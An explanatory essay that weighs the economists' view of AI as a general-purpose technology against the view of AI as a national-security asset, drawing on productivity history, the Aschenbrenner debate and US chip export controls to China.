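# AI as a general-purpose technology or as a national-security asset: the economists' case and its critics

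## What economists mean by a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention in the industries that use it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). On this view, AI is an input that creates value when hospitals, banks and factories build on it, so a government that wants this value should favor the spread of AI.

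Writers on national security instead compare AI to the atomic bomb. They argue that advanced AI is mainly a source of military and state power, and that government should therefore control who builds it and who gets it. Some also expect the state to take over its development. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a US government project to build it.

Much of American policy depends on which comparison is closer, including what US firms may sell abroad, what the government subsidises and whether it should own part of an AI company.

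### The 1995 model

The economists' case goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, "General purpose technologies: Engines of growth?" They wanted to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a handful of technologies, and they gave such technologies three defining properties. Many industries use them as an input. They have a lot of room to improve. They also have what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarities, which means that improving the technology makes invention more profitable in the application sectors (the industries that use it), and invention in those sectors makes it more profitable to improve the technology.

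The theory relies mostly on that last property. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes at length a passage in which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that electric motors let manufacturers design better factories as well as cut their energy bills. Firms that build products around a microchip likewise add technical advances of their own, and much of the gain comes from those advances.

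A problem arises because different firms make the two halves of the invention. The maker pays for an improvement but cannot charge users for everything it is worth to them. A user industry pays for its own redesign, but part of the benefit goes to the maker as extra demand. User industries also benefit one another. Each one that redesigns enlarges the market, which pays for the next improvement, and all the others get that improvement too.

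A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. A maker can improve its technology at a cost of 6, and two industries can each redesign their work at a cost of 4. If all three invest, each industry gains 10, so the total gain is 20 and the total cost is 14. Suppose the maker's prices capture only a quarter of the 20. The maker would earn 5 after spending 6, so it doesn't invest, even though the three together would have gained a net 6. A purchase commitment worth more than 1 to the maker would change its decision. The industries could afford one, because together they would net 7, but each would rather the other paid for it.

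Higher prices help only up to a point. The maker needs at least 30% of the gain to cover its cost, but if it takes more than 60%, the industries cannot cover theirs. Even a share between those limits may not be enough. At 40%, the maker earns 8 if both industries redesign but only 4, less than its cost, if one does, so it invests only if it expects both to redesign. Neither industry will redesign unless it expects the improvement to arrive, so all three can wait for each other indefinitely.

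Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that arm's-length markets will deliver "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. The theory therefore does not by itself support laissez-faire, and it leaves room for subsidies and for a large buyer who commits early, roughly the part US military and space agencies played for integrated circuits in the early 1960s. It gives no reason for state ownership either. A state that owned the maker would take the full 20 into account, but in the example a contract worth slightly more than 1 gets the same improvement built, and owning the maker would not help with the redesign needed in the application sectors.

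The model also leaves out rival states and misuse, so adoption by any user is welcome. These omissions are serious if the security writers are even partly right.

### Why electricity took so long

Power stations were selling electricity in New York and London in 1882, but American factory productivity rose sharply only after the First World War. The economic historian Paul David tried to explain this delay in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", published when economists were also asking why computers had not raised productivity.

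David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, the ratio of output to the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Old factories caused much of the delay. A steam-powered plant typically had a central engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. These plants still worked, and scrapping them to go electric was not profitable, so many owners added motors to what they had. In this "group drive" arrangement, one motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The bigger gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine, because it made the shafts unnecessary. A factory without shafts could be a light, single-storey building with machines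 arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

To get all that, a firm more or less had to build a new plant. Firms built them in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good and power from the regional utilities had become much cheaper. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

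David and Wright give the labour market as much weight as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave employers good reason to reorganise. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electricity with information technology and found the two eras similar, except that electricity was adopted more broadly and productivity slowed more in the computer era. Two cases are little basis for predicting a third, and it would be a mistake to treat forty years as the standard delay.

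### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain this history in terms of accounting. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on things its balance sheet does not record as assets, such as retraining staff and working out new procedures. They give the example of a company that moves its customers to online ordering. While its staff write the software and teach customers to use it, they are not producing goods for sale. The statistics count their hours but not what they have built, so the company looks less productive than it is. A few years later, the new system raises output with no visible new input, and the company looks more productive than it is. Over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

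In words, their equation runs as follows. For each type of capital, multiply three quantities:

- the hidden investment (including the cost of disruption) that goes with each dollar of visible investment
- visible investment as a share of output
- the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock

Add up the results, and the sum is true productivity growth minus measured productivity growth.

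Suppose each dollar of visible investment comes with two dollars of hidden investment, visible investment is 1% of output, and investment grows by 30% a year while the capital stock grows by 10%. The statistics then understate productivity growth by 2 × 1% × 20%, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment growth later drops to 5% while the capital stock still grows by 10%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.1 points a year. The error disappears when the two growth rates are equal, even if the hidden spending continues.

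Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden spending from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference should reflect the unrecorded ones. In their data on listed US companies from 1961 to 2017, a dollar of research and development capital was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of market value, depending on the specification.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could explain the slowdown in US growth after 2010. AI could account for the whole shortfall in 2017, about $107 billion, only if firms had made $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for every visible dollar they put into AI. They considered this "not implausible" for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was far smaller. In a later version of the paper, they estimated that true US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. They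 found strong J-curve effects for software and weaker ones for computer hardware, and described AI's effects as "small but growing".

The method assumes that the stock market values firms correctly. In a bubble, it would count inflated share prices as hidden capital. A more awkward problem for forecasting is that measured productivity would be low both at the bottom of a J-curve and if the technology were a disappointment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second explanation, which the economist Robert Gordon had argued for, but their equation cannot rule it out in advance.

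### Does AI qualify?

In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote only that AI was "potentially" pervasive and could spawn complementary innovation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examined the three properties in a 2025 working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* It concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, "appears to exhibit" all of them, though the evidence was early and the productivity gains might take time. *AI and the Economy*, a survey of the field from September 2026, states without qualification that AI has all three. But it gives each property one sentence and no measurement, so it is better evidence of what economists now assume than of whether AI has these properties.

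Hardly anyone disputes that AI meets the criterion of continuing improvement. Innovational complementarity is much harder to observe, because it requires evidence that the technology's users are themselves inventing. Some evidence comes from programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI leads programmers to experiment more with unfamiliar libraries (ready-made packages of code) and to combine libraries in ways nobody had before. This is the right sort of evidence, but software is the industry closest to AI, so a similar finding for hospitals or freight companies would count for more.

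Many surveys measure how widely AI is used, and their results differ a lot depending on whom they ask. The US Census Bureau runs a nationally representative survey of businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a special AI supplement to that survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, and reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI much more. Firms' plans implied that the share of firms using AI would reach 22% within six months. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share moved between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, which looks like slightly slower growth than firms had planned.

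AI adoption has risen steeply over the longer term, but the published series exaggerates the rise because the survey question changed. The Census Bureau used to ask firms about AI in "producing goods or services", and since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the earlier, narrower question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, uses data that end before the change and finds that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

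Individuals report far more use than firms do. In a separate November 2025 survey, which Allen cites alongside the Census figures, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap is probably because large firms have more workers. Another part may be because people use chatbots on their own initiative, in jobs that nobody has redesigned. If so, much current adoption resembles group drive, in which a new electric motor turned the old shafts.

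Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, write that generative AI's effect on labour productivity "remains uncertain". They distinguish innovations whose effect on productivity growth fades once everyone has them from general-purpose technologies, which can sustain growth by prompting further inventions. Adoption figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two. On present evidence, the case for calling AI a general-purpose technology is strong on improvement and fairly strong on breadth, but still mostly a forecast on prompting further inventions, the property Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cared about most.

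### Is the label only hindsight?

One might object that economists apply the term "general-purpose technology" after the fact. They call electricity one because they know it transformed the economy, then cite the category as a reason to expect the next candidate to do the same. The term's history partly supports this objection. By the late 1990s, scholars had applied it to the waterwheel, the railway, the laser, the factory system and even chemical engineering. David and Wright, who find the concept useful, worried that it "may be getting out of hand" and doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions.

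They replied by tightening the concept. They argued that some of the technologies on the list are better seen as offshoots of a more fundamental breakthrough, and others as separate developments that happened to combine, as electric power and the assembly line did. Another reply is that the three properties can be observed before the economic gains arrive, by counting the industries that use a technology and looking for new inventions among its users. The label came before the gains at least in the case of AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed as a candidate in 2018, when its measurable effect on the economy was tiny.

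That only partly answers the charge of circularity. Nobody has set a threshold for how widely a technology must be used to qualify. If AI is a general-purpose technology, economists know where to look for its effects, but they can infer very little about when those effects will come or how large they will be.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to oppose the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those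 products, and argues that each has its own speed limit. AI can therefore improve rapidly on benchmarks while hospitals and insurers barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a worldview and as their median expectation, without probabilities. They argue that drastic measures based on the premise that superintelligence would be hard to control would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb harm. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the gap between trying AI and depending on it by noting that perhaps 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much of their work time they use it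 for still matters.

The emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. The 2025 essay held that keeping AI under control needs no drastic policy intervention, while the new one says that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change". They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials may hold back AI-designed drugs, but ask how to make trials faster.

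Any argument from electricity has a weak point, because dynamos could not redesign factories. People had to do it, and the pace depended on how quickly they learned and how quickly old plants wore out. If AI systems could do much of the reorganising themselves, or speed up their own development by automating AI research, the historical delays would be a poor guide. Kapoor and colleagues say they take automated AI research seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as the models improve.

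## Is AI an input or a weapon?

The best-known case for treating AI as a weapon is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. His argument starts from the possibility that AI will automate its own research. He forecasts a government project in the chapter *IV. The Project*.

### From faster computers to a government project

Aschenbrenner expects companies to keep multiplying the computing power behind their models while researchers make the algorithms more efficient. By 2027 or 2028, he writes, AI agents will start to automate software engineering and other office work. Around then he also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Copies of it could then do AI research day and night, and superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, would soon follow.

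Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, some of them working on weapons, who compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition had, by his estimate, a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

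This is the weakest step in the argument. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops to use them, whereas a country ahead in AI would still have to turn its models into weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robots to run the factories, so his military forecast also depends on his forecast about robotics.

He thought China could stay in the race by building power stations and data centres faster than the US and by stealing what American AI companies know. He considered the companies' security so poor that theft would be easy. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model.

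Aschenbrenner concludes that private companies cannot be left in charge of AGI. He argues that only a government can provide the vetting, monitoring and guarded sites needed to keep Chinese intelligence out, and he thinks this reason alone is almost sufficient. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what would be the strongest weapon in the world, and he doubts that competing start-ups would slow down for safety. He grants that AI has civilian uses but points out that nuclear technology did too, and he puts AGI in a category "more like nukes than the internet".

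Aschenbrenner suggests that the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, so the government would not necessarily own them. He expects the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and he expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed.

Five months after his essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders first in suppliers' queues. So private firms would do much of the work, and the recommendation does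 not mention secrecy or state ownership.

It also defines AGI loosely, as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme might meet the first standard years before the second. Axios (2025) described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China, at a time when the Trump administration and Congress planned little AI regulation. Under those conditions, the Commission's proposal was mostly a request for money and priority.

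### What governments did with electricity

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics, replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024. He accepted the main premises that investment in AI will grow enormously, that it will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he denied that these premises imply a Manhattan Project for AI, because the same reasoning would have predicted one for electricity. Electricity improved quickly and gave countries that had it a huge advantage over those without it, and every tank and missile depends on it. Yet private inventors and companies developed it, and governments mostly bought it. Tabarrok makes much the same argument about steel, explosives, computing and the internet.

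Governments could leave these industries in private hands because the ability to generate electricity is not enough to build a B-2 bomber. A country also needs particular engineers and blueprints, which the US can guard while leaving the earlier stages of production open. Tabarrok argues that nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain and final demand the government oversees.

Tabarrok's proposed test for AI is how much someone must add to a model before it is militarily useful. If AGI turns out to be a single system that serves as oracle and army, carrying out any task on command, he agrees that governments will fight hard to keep it from everyone else. If it is "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge, governments can leave most of the AI industry alone and protect the military applications.

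Tabarrok thought Aschenbrenner's own evidence pointed to the second picture. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2% unaided. With Devin, which adds "scaffolding" (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), the figure rose to between 14% and 23%. Military users would also have to supply context, such as war plans and weapon designs, which armed forces already know how to keep secret.

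The evidence from scaffolding is weaker now that AI companies train their models to use tools and work through long tasks. A few engineers can also build a good scaffold in months, so scaffolding is a poor barrier. Context is a better one, but it only protects American secrets. It would not stop China from running a stolen American model with Chinese engineers and Chinese war plans, which is what Aschenbrenner feared. Tabarrok's argument is therefore stronger against taking over the AI industry than against keeping its best models away from rivals.

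### Does AI have a hard step?

Another reply is that AI, unlike electricity, has a step that governments can block. The basic principles of the atomic bomb have been public for decades, but few countries can enrich enough uranium to make one, so inspectors and intelligence agencies watch enrichment closely. Dynamos were never scarce in that way. Leading AI models are trained on very large numbers of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and a company can restrict access to the weights that training produces.

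The comparison with enrichment is partly sound. A stolen kilogram of enriched uranium is still only one kilogram, but whoever steals a model's weights can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. That is a strong reason to guard weights, and the best part of Aschenbrenner's case.

Chips make a less dependable barrier. Aschenbrenner himself attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. A chip shortage can therefore keep a rival from matching the newest model, but matching last year's gets easier. He also thought that China could make adequate chips and could probably mass-produce them within a few years. He noted that China had built roughly as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the US has in total. If he is right about China, the chip barrier that makes AI resemble the bomb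 is already weak.

Even a firm barrier would not justify a government project. States control uranium enrichment without running the steel and electronics industries that a bomb programme also needs. The AI equivalent would be to restrict chips, as the US already does, and protect the weights of the strongest models, while leaving research and applications to private firms.

### Software flaws and broken codes

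Tabarrok's test was mostly a thought experiment in 2024. By 2026, AI models were finding serious flaws in widely used software and weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. These abilities are much closer to weapons than electricity was.

A user can search for software flaws by giving a model the program's code, somewhere to run it and an instruction. Programmers find bugs in their own work the same way, so a government has no secret final step to guard. An attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack, get into the target's network and know what to do there. Agents can help with some of that, but attacking a defended military network also requires intelligence about the target that a general model does not have. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they then have to write the fixes and persuade everyone to install them.

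In cryptography, the discovery can be most of the weapon. A method for breaking a code costs nothing to copy, and its user may need only intercepted messages and enough computing power. The damage depends on who relies on the code. Designers can withdraw a scheme that is still a proposal without anyone losing secrets, but replacing one that banks and armies already use may take years.

In cyber operations and codebreaking, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and Kapoor and colleagues see AI pulling furthest ahead on such tasks. AI might also improve the design of a missile or submarine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and train a crew. On present evidence, AI is close to a weapon in cyberspace and codebreaking, and an input almost everywhere else. That is far short of the decisive advantage in Aschenbrenner's argument, which would require AI to speed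 up the building and fielding of physical weapons too.

### The nuclear analogy

In early 2026, the nuclear analogy became central to a public argument after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked what would follow if the comparison were right.

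Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. To the extent that AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, he argues, Anthropic must either accept the government's authority over how its models are used or expect the state to destroy it or remove Amodei. He also sees a good democratic argument for elected control, but he bases his own argument on power, because governments have the weapons and will not tolerate a rival.

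The argument depends entirely on its conditional premise. Thompson says that current models obviously do not yet rival the US military. He also favours open-source models because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. Few people would recommend distributing nuclear weapons for that reason, so his position is hard to reconcile with a literal analogy between AI and nuclear weapons.

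The economist Noah Smith sides with Thompson in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026), arguing from the state's monopoly on force. If a private militia can defeat a government, that government can no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. People in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. If they are right, Smith argues, no state can let companies keep full control of those systems, and the companies must submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

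Smith says there is no third option, but private firms already build fighter jets without ending the state's monopoly on force, because the law decides who may buy and use them. AI poses a harder problem because a jet maker has no air force, whereas an AI company runs its own models in data centres it controls or rents. If those models could fight, the company would have an army as soon as it finished training them. Smith's argument is therefore good for systems that can use military force on their own, but it has little bearing on other systems.

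Smith also worries that AI agents, which anyone can use without a licence, could help an angry individual carry out a cyberattack or obtain a dangerous virus. Yet he compares them to cars, which can kill a crowd but which governments let people own because banning them would devastate the economy. So he accepts the weapon comparison, but weighs it against the productivity gains that economists expect from AI.

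In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. He writes that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization, with thousands of uses across the economy. Industrialization also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses rather than giving the government absolute control over industry. Patel would likewise outlaw destructive acts such as cyberattacks, whether or not AI carries them out, and limit what governments may do with AI, especially in surveillance.

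Laws against destructive uses work best when the police can catch offenders before they do too much damage, which may not be possible with an engineered virus. For the most destructive industrial products, governments also restricted some of the ingredients, including enriched uranium and the chemicals used to make nerve gas. That history supports banning destructive uses and controlling a few dangerous inputs, but not state control of the whole industry.

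Patel also rejects the analogy because several companies can build leading models, so the government can buy from one that accepts its terms. He expects firms to be able to train models as good as those of March 2026 within about a year. He agrees that a company with an insurmountable lead and the ability to build robot armies should not be private, so he disagrees with Thompson and Smith largely about how many firms will have models close to the best. Competition makes a private takeover less likely but puts dangerous abilities in more hands, and Patel admits that it would let a government find a supplier willing to help with mass surveillance.

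### Electricity at war

The history of industry, which Tabarrok and Patel use to argue against state control, also shows how much an industrial input can matter in war. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the economists' theory to armed forces, with branches such as the navy in place of industries. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes war through many separate applications and through higher industrial output, and that both effects take decades.

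Electricity is their test case. In 1911 a magazine predicted that devastating waves of electricity would make guns obsolete by 1950. As late as the 1930s, the British Air Ministry worried about a German "death ray" and consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt, who thought radio detection was more promising. Radio detection became radar, and no death ray was ever built. Electricity also gave armies searchlights, telephones and wireless, and let a warship aim and fire its big guns together.

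Ding and Dafoe give cheap electricity much of the credit for wartime production. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Electricity was not the only cause, but the example shows how a technology can help win a war by increasing what factories produce.

It also shows that governments were sometimes more than customers. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas so that arms factories would have enough. During the Second World War, the British government paid for "shadow factories" that electrical manufacturers ran. Tabarrok is right that nobody put electrical research into a secret project, but governments did decide who got electricity in an emergency.

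In the most original part of their paper, Ding and Dafoe predict that commercial technologies like AI will widen the gap between strong and weak armies, whereas some scholars expect these technologies to spread quickly and narrow it. Ding and Dafoe argue that a military needs a large civilian industry to supply equipment and trained people. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But it had few electrical engineers and imported critical components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian marching orders sent by radio and captured about 100,000 men.

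Russia was generally poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and find Russia much closer to Britain. This supports their argument, but only partly, because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that they have studied only one general-purpose technology.

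If their theory holds for AI, an army gains more from a country full of competent AI engineers than from a few brilliant ones. Aschenbrenner proposes nearly the opposite, a few hundred researchers at a secure site. Under their theory, the diffusion that economists want for growth would also strengthen the military, so secrecy that slowed diffusion would do military harm.

Ding and Dafoe's timetable is more doubtful. Counting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, they suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if it follows the same path as electricity. They wrote before ChatGPT, and armed forces have since moved quickly. Stratechery quotes a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was on the screens of US officials as they monitored the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. One early use does not refute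 their theory, because they distinguish a technology's first use in war from its general adoption. For example, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the navy's global radio network was still patchy in 1914.

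## Export controls and industrial policy

Whether the US should sell AI chips to China depends largely on how AI makes a country powerful. If power comes from diffusion, a country gains by spreading AI through its own economy and selling it abroad, because foreign sales help pay for the next improvement. If power comes from reaching some threshold first, such as AI that can automate AI research, delaying a rival by a year or two may be worth a large commercial loss.

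### Diffusion or a threshold

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Engines of Power* with Allan Dafoe, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country rises by spreading new technology through its economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as is commonly believed. In the late nineteenth century, chemicals was one of the newest industries, and German firms came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the US overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American industry and the use of specialised machines to make interchangeable parts. He also examines Japan, whose firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the US, but computers spread faster and more widely through the US economy.

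The US also had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials, so the machine-tool case cannot isolate the effect of diffusion. Ding's theory also does not settle whether to sell chips to a rival. Companies need chips to run AI models as well as to train them, so American chips would help China spread AI through its own economy. The theory more clearly supports adoption at home and chip sales to friendly countries.

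On the threshold view, banning chip sales to China is a gamble. Suppose the sales are worth $50 billion a year to the US, and reaching the threshold first is worth $10 trillion. A one-year ban then pays for itself if it raises America's chance of getting there first by more than half a percentage point. If there is no threshold, the ban costs $50 billion and only slows a rival. Both dollar figures are invented, and nobody can measure a half-point change in such a probability, so people who agree on what the chips can do can still disagree about the ban.

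### Is superintelligence close?

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the government, tried to bring these premises into the open in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models or waiting to imitate them. For a China that is racing, their advice on chip controls comes to this:

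| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten as far as the US can enforce | Use controls to buy time; they are useless if China has good chips of its own |
| AI levels off | Keep controls, but don't hinder sales of American AI in other countries | Expect little benefit and possibly some harm |

The month after the essay appeared, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used the same framework to reach the opposite conclusion. It argued that AI scaling seemed "to have hit a wall" and that future progress would come from useful applications. In that case, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies.

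AI progress did not stall. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 45.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The economist Joshua Gans likened earlier models to "enthusiastic but slightly incompetent PhD students" and Fable to a future Nobel laureate who was still a student. His is only one user's impression, but the flaws that AI models found in software and cryptography during 2026 also suggest continued progress. This evidence doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but it does remove the main reason Brookings gave for loosening the controls.

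The rest of the Brookings argument, about copying, has held up better. DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable open-source models despite the controls, and Brookings adds that another Chinese company, Zhipu, matched American coding tools using only Chinese chips. Cybersecurity gives a rough idea of the gap between American and Chinese models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws to release generally. About three months later, a security firm claimed that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had caught up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, thought this was overstated, because GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws but there was no sign that it could combine them into working attacks on its own, as Mythos could. He expected some open-source model to do so within months.

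A lag of months makes it hard to argue that controls have locked China out, but it doesn't show that China can do without American chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. An export lawyer suggested that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, some of the evidence that controls don't matter instead shows that Chinese developers can get around them, which can be a reason either to fix the controls or to drop them.

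### What DeepSeek showed

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed the side effects of chip controls in a January 2025 column, which he excerpted in the Marginal Revolution post *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?*. DeepSeek had just trained a very good model for relatively little money. Cowen wrote that US policy had limited China's use of high-quality chips, "with the accompanying national-security benefits", but had also sped up work on AI systems that didn't need them. He worried less about DeepSeek itself than about the chance that such methods could put comparable systems within reach of Russia, Iran or Pakistan.

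Cowen left open whether the trade-off would prove favourable, and he did not call the controls a failure. He thought somebody would almost certainly have found cheaper methods without the controls, which limits how much of the damage one can blame on them.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the controls in an essay later that month. He argued that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the usual fall in costs, and that AI companies spend such savings on training stronger models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, so China's ability to keep up would still depend partly on its supply. Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI companies, which gives him an obvious interest in the controls. His argument is compatible with Cowen's. A government worried about Iran should care more about the spread of cheaper methods, and one worried about a race with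 China more about the supply of chips.

### The H200 experiment

The Trump administration chose a policy between a ban and free trade. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The government collected the surcharge by having the chips pass through the US and charging a tariff on them. The H200 is powerful but well below Nvidia's best chip. According to Brookings, the government also capped sales to China at 50% of the volume sold to American customers and required checks on buyers to prevent military use.

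Neither framing explains the fee very well. A quarter of the price is no compensation if the chips could help a rival win a decisive advantage, and if they are ordinary inputs, the fee only makes American chips less competitive. An economist could defend the fee as a tax on the harm each sale does to national security, but the government would then have to estimate that harm, and 25% looks more like a negotiated figure than an estimate.

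Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and said China's leaders couldn't believe their luck. Yet the Chinese government mostly turned the chips away. By May 2026, the US had licensed about 10 Chinese companies to buy them, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) found that none had arrived. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal". The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

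Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in its third quarter. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

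The commercial case for loosening export controls is weaker because the Chinese government protected its chipmakers from competition even when the US was willing to sell. Brookings was still right that a ban protects them too. The prediction that the H200 decision would hand over America's advantage is also weaker, because few of the chips reached mainland China.

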